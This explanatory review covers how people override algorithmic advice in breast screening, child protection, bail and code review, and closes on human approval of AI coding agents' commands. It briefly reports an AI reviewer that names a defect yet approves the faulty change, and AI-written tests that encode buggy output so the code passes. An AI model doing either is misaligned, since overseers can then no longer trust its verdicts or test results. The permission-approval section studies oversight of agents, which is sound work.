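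Not every interval cancer was visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31%, even though they knew the women had it, which makes faint signs easier to find.

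The AI can also correctly give a mammogram a high score but mark the wrong place as cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* checked the AI's marks on 46 interval cancers. The AI had marked the correct place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. Studies that record only whether the AI flagged the woman will therefore overstate how many cancers it located.

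Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment, so not every cancer should count as a missed opportunity. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI detected in Lehnen and colleagues' study were of a type that tends to grow slowly. In PRAIM, 61 of the 204 safety-net cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Interval cancers are better evidence of harm from a rejected flag because they are typically found through symptoms.

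The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a complete AI-supported programme leaves more interval cancers than standard screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to ecancer, 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group had interval cancers over two years, compared with 93 of 52,872 in the control group.

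This difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse when radiologists were free to reject the AI's marks. The result covers the whole programme, with no separate figure for women whose scans had AI marks that the radiologists rejected.

### When radiologists follow a wrong rating

Radiologists can also trust AI too much, as they did in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described earlier. The supposed AI suggested categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammogram findings. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust it before any wrong ones appeared. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that when a suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced readers had an accuracy of 24.8%, little better than beginners.

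The direction of the error mattered most for inexperienced radiologists. When the suggestion was too high, they followed it significantly more than their colleagues did. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a screening programme, following such suggestions could lead to needless recalls.

AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI missed some cancers. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked less often and for less time at the cancers the AI had missed.

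These results are compatible with the heavy discounting in ScreenTrustCAD, because the two groups of readers saw the AI's output at different points. Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw the AI's rating while forming their own. The Swedish radiologists had already read the images, and acting on an AI-only flag meant recalling a woman whom both readers had cleared. People may accept advice more readily before they have decided than afterwards, although nobody has tested that explanation by varying only the timing in these programmes.

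PRAIM's software gave advice at both points, since radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they read the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that tag and 30 seconds on those with no tag. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. In the control group, where they could not see the tags during reading, they found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group.

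This shortfall of 16 cancers could mean that the tags made radiologists less watchful, but the evidence is weak. The numbers are small, and the two groups differed because some radiologists switched to other viewing software for examinations that were not tagged as normal. The shortfall is also much smaller than the 204 cancers that followed accepted alerts.

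## Child protection and bail: officials who depart from a risk score

Officials who use risk scores often know things that the software does not, whereas a radiologist and a screening program mostly judge the same image. For example, a child-protection worker hears what a caller says about a child today, while the score may depend entirely on old records. This is the best argument for letting officials overrule the score, but it holds only if the extra information is relevant and they use it well.

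### When the Allegheny tool displayed wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether an investigator should visit the family. The tool uses county records, such as past child-welfare contact and criminal history, to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", although screeners can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

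For a time, a fault made the tool read some of its inputs as zero, so it displayed wrong scores. Most were close to the correct value, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. They left out reports about families already under investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate, since screeners had no choice about those. If screeners had followed the tool, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike, whether or not that score was correct.

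| What the screener saw | Was it right? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory label | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Label was wrong | 57% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to investigate when a middling score was too low. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they investigated at roughly the same rate whatever the display showed, even if the score was more than 12 points too low.

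Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, and below the highest scores they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. As a result, the fault was more likely to cause an unnecessary investigation of a family than to hide a family that needed attention. Screeners may find it easier to notice a troubling history that the score missed than to notice that too little evidence supports a high score.

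Investigators' later decisions support the screeners' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But this evidence covers only families that screeners chose to investigate.

The screeners could compensate for a wrong score without realising it was wrong, because they had the caller's account and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool processed them incorrectly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well. The study compares screeners' decisions with the score that a working tool would have given, not with what happened to the children. It is therefore good evidence that people can compensate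 for a broken tool, but it cannot show that their decisions are better than a working tool's scores.

### Later studies of child protection

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule of following the score alone. The rule would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, which reduced the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1. On balance, then, screeners were more lenient than the score, especially towards Black children. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the rule would also have investigated more children overall.

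The same researchers had originally found the rule more accurate than the screeners (51.0% against 46.5%). After the county supplied corrected data and advised them to exclude different cases, the screeners scored higher (50.4% against 48.4%). The researchers no longer claim that either was more accurate. The measure is also weak because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

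Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the score-only rule purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before it, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months. False positives and false negatives, judged by later removals, fell for both groups. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. Their comparison shows that screeners did better with the tool than without it, but doesn't test whether they were right to override it.

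A randomised trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), comes closer to answering that question. Teams of about five social workers decided together which reports to investigate. They could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. The score was based mostly on past contact with child protection and did not take the current allegation into account. It could therefore be low for a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even though state law required an investigation, and high for a child with a long history whose current report did not describe abuse or neglect.

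The trial followed 4,681 children through hospital records, which exist whether or not a team investigated. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result alone was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046).

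The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate at the same level of risk, not by following the score more closely. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the tool did not lead them to investigate more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score prompted them to discuss who had custody and what had changed in the family. Most of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

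A direct check on lenient overrides is to look at children who had the highest score, 20, but whom teams did not investigate. Their later hospital-recorded harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, and about 0.1 above when teams had it. The difference is suggestive (p = 0.070) and implies that requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would probably have gained little. Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the algorithm would outperform the algorithm alone. Their estimate of harm points that way, but under assumptions that favoured a score-only rule, they could not statistically distinguish the teams' results from the rule's.

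### Judging bail decisions when the outcome is unseen

When a bail judge detains someone whom an algorithm would release, the decision removes the evidence that could prove it wrong, because nobody can see whether the defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Verification bias causes a similar problem in breast screening, but a missed cancer often appears later.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of arrest for a new offence, and recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for new offences. The law allowed judges to consider only these two forms of misconduct, so the judges and the algorithm had the same goal.

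The direction of overrides differed between the two settings.

| Setting | More lenient than the tool | Harsher than the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Closed 34% of reports with a mandatory label | Investigated about 30% of reports with the lowest scores |
| Bail | Released 54% of defendants recommended for detention | Detained 12% of defendants recommended for release |

In Allegheny a low score was not a recommendation to close the report, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The bail judges rejected a far larger share of recommendations to detain than of recommendations to release, but recommendations to release were much more common. In 1,000 cases, judges would release about 85 defendants against the recommendation and detain about 100 against it. The defendants they detained against the recommendation had more previous arrests than those they released in line with it, and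 were more likely to be non-white, homeless or without a telephone number. Judges were more likely to release defendants against the recommendation if the defendants had fewer previous arrests or faced drug or traffic charges.

A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct simply because of a preference for release, not because of poor predictions. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

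Δ = M_J(r) − M_A(r)

Here r is the share of defendants the judge releases, M_J(r) is the misconduct rate among those defendants, and M_A(r) is what the rate would be if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest risk scores. A positive Δ means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

Court records give M_J directly but not M_A, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. To estimate M_A, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a given shift and period, so the judges saw similar defendants on average. They took all defendants at or below a certain risk score and plotted the misconduct rate among those each judge released against that judge's release rate for the group. They then fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing.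 If judges who release 80% of the group see a misconduct rate of 16%, and judges who release 90% see 15%, the line reaches 14% at full release. Repeating this for different scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates.

By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same share of people. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than random release, though this figure is much less certain (a standard error of 14 points). Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

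The averages show how judges could do worse than chance. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released then missed court or were arrested again. If judges had released everyone, the estimated rate is 14.7%. Both figures can be true only if about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again after release, which would mean judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. The 9% is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

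The method relies on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also care more about serious crimes than missed court dates, but 91% did worse when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its social cost. These figures cover each judge's decisions as a whole, so they don't measure override precision. A judge who does worse than the algorithm overall can still be right in many individual overrides.

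### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and not just by luck. Angelova and colleagues used each judge's performance in the first half of their cases to predict their performance in the second half. Each extra percentage point of predicted misconduct, relative to the algorithm, corresponded to 0.69 points more misconduct in the second half.

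The better judges differed from the others in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. Both groups treated the information that the algorithm used in much the same way, and the better judges overrode the algorithm no less often. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better, although former police officers were less likely to be among them.

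The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They also gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers, such as evidence that a defendant had threatened someone. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported putting more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race, than the weaker ones did.

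Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a very serious violent crime, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The fall was 5.6 points among weaker judges, while better judges showed no significant change. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants. Most of the additional people detained were ones the algorithm recommended releasing, and the misconduct rate among those released did not detectably fall.

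The better judges may also have changed defendants' behaviour instead of predicting it more accurately. They ordered drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 percentage points more often than the weaker judges, and pretrial supervision 12.8 points more often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage comes from the conditions they attached to release. Their judgement would still be useful, but that part of the advantage would not show that their overrides picked out the right people.

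Judges' responses to an algorithm can also depend on the consequences for themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it can share the blame if the decision turns out badly.

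### When private information helps

The child-protection teams had more useful private information than the bail judges. They discussed the current allegation, which their software could not use. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. Much of what they knew beyond the algorithm's inputs was a few details in that report. The studies measure success differently, so they cannot show how much of the contrast in their results is due to this difference in information, but the results within the bail study are consistent with that explanation.

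Hiring managers may have more information because they can meet applicants, but this does not guarantee better decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, new employees stayed about 15% longer as a result of the test. Managers who overruled its recommendations more often made worse hires on average, even with similar applicants. Among the bail judges, by contrast, the frequency of overrides did not predict performance.

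A simple model shows how an expert can have real information and still make a prediction worse. Suppose an algorithm's prediction misses a relevant fact whose effect on the outcome is U. An official forms an impression of that effect, U + N, where N is noise from irrelevant details, mood or recent events. If U and N are independent and average zero, and the official adds a share w of the impression to the prediction, the remaining error is (1 − w)U − wN. The adjustment reduces the average squared error if

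w < 2σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_N²),

where σ_U and σ_N are the standard deviations of U and N. An official who acts on the whole impression (w = 1) improves the prediction only if the noise is smaller than the real information. If the noise is twice as large, the limit is 0.4 and the best weight is 0.2. An official with full discretion may therefore do harm with information that would have helped in a smaller dose.

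### Testing whether experts add information

Comparing accuracy cannot show whether experts have information that the algorithm lacks, because noise may hide it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that looks for the information directly. Let X be the algorithm's inputs, D the expert's decision and Y what actually happened. If the expert adds nothing, then

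Y ⊥ D | X,

which means that among cases with the same inputs, the decision tells us nothing more about the outcome.

The test pairs cases with identical or very similar inputs. A computer randomly keeps or swaps the expert's two decisions in each pair, counts the errors across all pairs, and repeats this many times. If the expert has no information beyond the inputs, the real decisions should do about as well as the swapped ones. If they do better than almost all the swapped versions, the expert must know something relevant that is not in the inputs.

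Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score was calculated from nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or would have had to return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors were right in 55% of cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60%, and would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

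Yet the doctors passed the test easily. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made no difference to the number of errors in 956 pairs, increased it in 42 and reduced it in 2. If the doctors had used no information beyond the nine facts, increases and reductions should have been about equally common, so this is like getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. The score ignores blood-thinning drugs, for example, which the doctors may have learned about from patients.

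Passing the test shows that doctors have useful information, but it doesn't show how much weight to give that information or that doctors should be free to overrule the score. Here the information made a difference in only 44 of 1,000 pairs. A hospital could instead try to add the missing facts to the score or combine the score with the doctor's judgement.

The test is harder to apply to child protection and bail. When a tool uses hundreds of inputs, few families match on all of them, although researchers could match families on the score and test whether workers add anything to it. In bail cases, detained defendants have no outcome to compare. In child protection, an investigation may prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed, so a correct decision to investigate can look like a false alarm. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change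 the outcome.

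## Code written by AI: reviewers who must find the fault themselves

Developers who review code have an advantage over bail judges, because they can often check their judgement by running the program. In most software projects, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code with a description. A reviewer reads it and approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. Someone then merges the approved change into the shared code.

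AI systems now write many code changes, and people oversee this work in several ways. Sometimes the reviewer gets code with no suspected faults marked and has to find any that exist. Sometimes an analysis program or another AI system has already commented on the code, so the reviewer also has flags to accept or dismiss. People also supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, by approving or refusing individual commands before the agent runs them.

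### Finding defects without flags

Suppose an AI agent submits 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and reviewers reject 30 of the defective ones and no others. The log shows 30 overrides, all correct, so override precision is 100%. But the other 70 defective changes are merged with no record of the defects, so review has only reduced the share of defective changes from 10% to about 7% (70 of the 970 merged).

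Real reviewers may find more than 30%, at least in easy conditions. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, from misleading documentation to logic errors. Developers working without AI help found a median of 50% of these problems. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and needed no specialist knowledge, and the developers could run them. Most of the programs came from public code collections, not an AI system, so the experiment measured general reviewing skill.

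In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements about what must be true at a given point in a program, such as that a list is sorted. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

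If we treat each judgement as a yes or no, these programmers would accept 51% of wrong assertions and reject 26% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 assertions were wrong, they would reject 49 of the wrong ones and 234 of the right ones, an override precision of only 17%. Under the condition worked out for face matching, such a review reduces errors only if fewer than about 65% of the assertions were right to begin with. A log of disagreements would at least reveal this problem, because most of the objections would turn out to be mistaken.

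Security flaws are easy to miss because the code can appear to work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which people programmed with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that the code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request instead of from the secure login session, so anyone could impersonate any account. Running the code normally would not have exposed this flaw, since an honest user's request contains the right identity. The other participant asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it raised some that the participant had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

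Reading every line of AI-written code does not guarantee that a reviewer will find the fault, and it may not take long. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 75% of experienced open-source developers said that they read every line of AI-written code. Screen recordings of 44 tasks showed that, when allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The trial did not plant errors to test whether developers would find them, and coding tools have changed a great deal since.

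### When reviewers know that AI wrote the code

Developers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted these changes less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence. If still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

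In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when the changes had passed the project's automated checks. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Both surveys asked about human-written code before AI-written code, which may have encouraged people to report a difference.

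Experiments that vary only the label have found much less effect on decisions. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code correction labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but participants accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. Telling reviewers that AI wrote a change is therefore unlikely to compensate for the change being hard to follow.

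Labelling code as AI-written can make reviewers look at it for longer without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. The jumps between the points they looked at were about as long as in unlabelled passages, which suggests that they did not read in more detail.

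Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which the label displayed. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped.

The surveys and experiments are compatible if reviewers feel more suspicious of AI-written code but often don't know what to do differently, since they can be suspicious without knowing which line is wrong. Twenty of the 32 participants in Khojah and colleagues' study said they applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code.

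### Changes that pass the tests

Automated tests give reviewers some independent evidence. A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. If every test passes, the reviewer must still decide whether to accept the code as sound or overrule the machine.

Developers use SWE-bench Verified to measure AI systems on real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a change to solve each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

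METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed automated tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so newer systems that can respond to feedback may do better.

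METR's adjustment offers a partial check on whether the maintainers were right. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. If half of the AI-written changes were good enough, and maintainers accepted 68% of those and none of the others, they would accept 34% of all the AI-written changes and reject 66%. Of those 66 percentage points, 16 would be mistaken rejections and 50 would be correct, for an override precision of about 76%.

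That is far above the 9% threshold for reporting an unflagged defect when a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. A maintainer who rejects a sound change wastes some of the developer's time, but accepting a bad one may pass the fault on to every user.

The estimate treats past merges as correct, which is debatable. Standards may have changed since, and the maintainers lacked some of the automated checks they normally use. They also rated the human-written changes as, on average, 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their rejections probably concerned small matters. If a maintainer rejects a change for poor style, no fact outside the project's own standards could prove the decision wrong, whereas a better test could show that a change fails to fix the reported problem.

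Tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. In this small sample, the grader was much more reliable when it failed a change than when it passed one.

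A passing test is even weaker evidence if the same AI system wrote both the code and the test. One of the errors Tufano and colleagues planted made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. The program should convert 16 to "10", but it gives "20". If an AI system works out the expected result from the faulty code, it may write a test that requires "20", and the program will pass.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which tests generated from faulty code found about 14% of faults, down from 25%. It points out that common ways of judging such tests favor bad ones, because a test with a mistaken expectation still passes and covers the changed code. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem aware of the problem. For AI-written changes, they were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence, and 55% wanted to reason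 through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human-written changes.

An AI system's own tests may remove many errors before a person sees the code. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a program written entirely by AI, notes that earlier measurements of error rates could not count mistakes that were fixed before the code was saved to the project's history. These fixes make AI-written code better than a count of first-draft errors would suggest. But the defects that reach the reviewer are the ones the tests missed, so passing tests give little help in finding them.

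### Rising volume and changing habits

Many AI-written changes get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review and AI agents alone had reviewed another 23%, which leaves about 16% with a recorded human review. Maintainers may have inspected others without leaving a comment, so the share reviewed by humans could be higher.

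A higher volume of code can make a log of overrides even more misleading. Suppose the agent in the 30% example doubles its output to 2,000 changes, 200 of them defective. The reviewers have no more time than before and now find only 15% of the defects. The log still shows 30 overrides, all correct, but the number of missed defects has risen from 70 to 170.

Reviewers also change their habits as they gain experience with AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave to agents' pull requests over about seven months in 2025, and split each person's reviews into an early and a late half.

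| | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest tenth. Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably became less careful as their workload grew. The longer delay does not show that reviewers spent more time reading, since a pull request may have waited longer in the queue.

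Another possible explanation is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality and that the agents were updated during the period. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would approve more of it but still inspect it as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. But fewer comments are weak evidence of less inspection, because a careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments.

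Better agents alone do not explain some other results in the study as easily. Approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, although the two increase together and are hard to separate. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. These results fit growing trust in AI agents, but nobody measured how many defects the reviewers missed early and late, which is needed to judge whether that trust was deserved.

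### Dismissing warnings and AI comments

Flags save the reviewer from searching the whole change, but someone still has to check each one. Static analysers, which look for bugs without running the program, have long had a reputation for false warnings. In the industrial setting studied in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations written by an AI model cut the average time to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three.

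How long a check takes affects which warnings are worth checking. If a missed bug leads to five hours of extra work later, a ten-minute check saves time overall when more than one warning in 30 is real. A three-minute check saves time when more than one in 100 is real. This calculation assumes that the developer recognises a real bug after reading the warning's explanation, which a persuasive but wrong explanation could make less likely.

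Developers dismiss many comments from AI reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, and rejected 56.3%, while the rest led to discussion. An earlier industrial study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), found that developers marked 26.2% of comments as "Won't Fix" or "Closed". The two studies' rates are not directly comparable because the tools, projects and ways of counting differed.

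Neither rate shows how many dismissals were right. A developer may fix something harmless just to resolve the tool's comment, or ignore a real bug for lack of time. Developers also have little reason to address comments on a change they have abandoned. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), they addressed only 17 of 570 comments from one AI tool on pull requests that they closed without merging.

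Developers' reasons are more informative, though they are still one side's account. Developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments about functional defects as invalid. They more often rejected comments about maintainability because the advice did not fit the project's practices. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), the most common reason for not adopting an AI agent's comment was that the developers had designed the code that way on purpose. Core project members gave 72% of these replies.

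Core developers may know things about a project that the AI reviewer does not, just as child-protection workers knew about the current allegation. But they may also defend a design because it is their own. A developer who replies that a choice was intentional had a reason for it, but the choice may still be unsafe.

Tufano and colleagues' experiment is a rare test of how people treat review comments that are known to be correct. Some developers received a review that identified every planted problem and were told that an AI had written it. They kept nearly all of its comments. Others received a review that GPT-4 had actually written, and they kept an average of 89% of the problems it raised. Developers accepted far fewer of CodeRabbit's comments, perhaps because keeping a comment in an experiment takes no further work, while accepting one at work means changing the code.

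Developers who received GPT-4's reviews found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone, even though the AI's reviews already contained 42% of them on average. If the developers had found half of the remaining problems, the total would have been about 71%. Instead, they mostly concentrated on the lines the AI had mentioned. Their reviews listed 11.8 problems on average, but about 7.1 of these came from the AI, so they added fewer than five of their own, while developers working alone reported 7.7. The AI's help did not save time either.

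The problems that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would explain part of the shortfall. Still, Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own. The developer would then first judge the whole change independently, including the lines the AI doesn't flag. A respondent quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that reviewers would otherwise assume the bot had mentioned every problem.

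AI reviewers have become much better since that experiment. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best model named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a model about five months older. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those people discovered only afterwards.

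At these rates, the AI in the 30% example would find about 24 of the 30 defects that people find and 45 of the 70 that they miss. Together, people and the AI would catch about 75 of the 100 defects. The AI adds more here than the people do, but without their own search the total would drop to about 69, because the AI misses about six of the defects they find. These figures are optimistic, because they are based on people acting on every correct comment and because the test includes only bugs that someone eventually found.

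The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. Their performance also dropped sharply on private code from a large company, where they more often needed to know about the wider project. A human reviewer with limited time could concentrate on these weaknesses instead of rereading what the AI checks well. Yang and colleagues' test does not show how many of the AI's other comments were wrong, so it cannot settle whether developers dismiss too many of them.

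An AI reviewer can also identify a defect and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At a high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as outside the task's requirements. A person who read only the verdicts would have missed the 16 correct warnings.

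### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission by default before editing files or running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

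A very high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer will approve almost everything if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless requests that would not help with the task. A careless user refuses one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful user has a detection rate of 100% and the careless user 10%. The approval rate does limit how many dangerous requests a user can catch. If more than 3% of requests are dangerous, a user who refuses only 3% must let some dangerous ones through.

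Anthropic measured detection directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier in its "auto mode", a program that blocks risky actions without asking the user.

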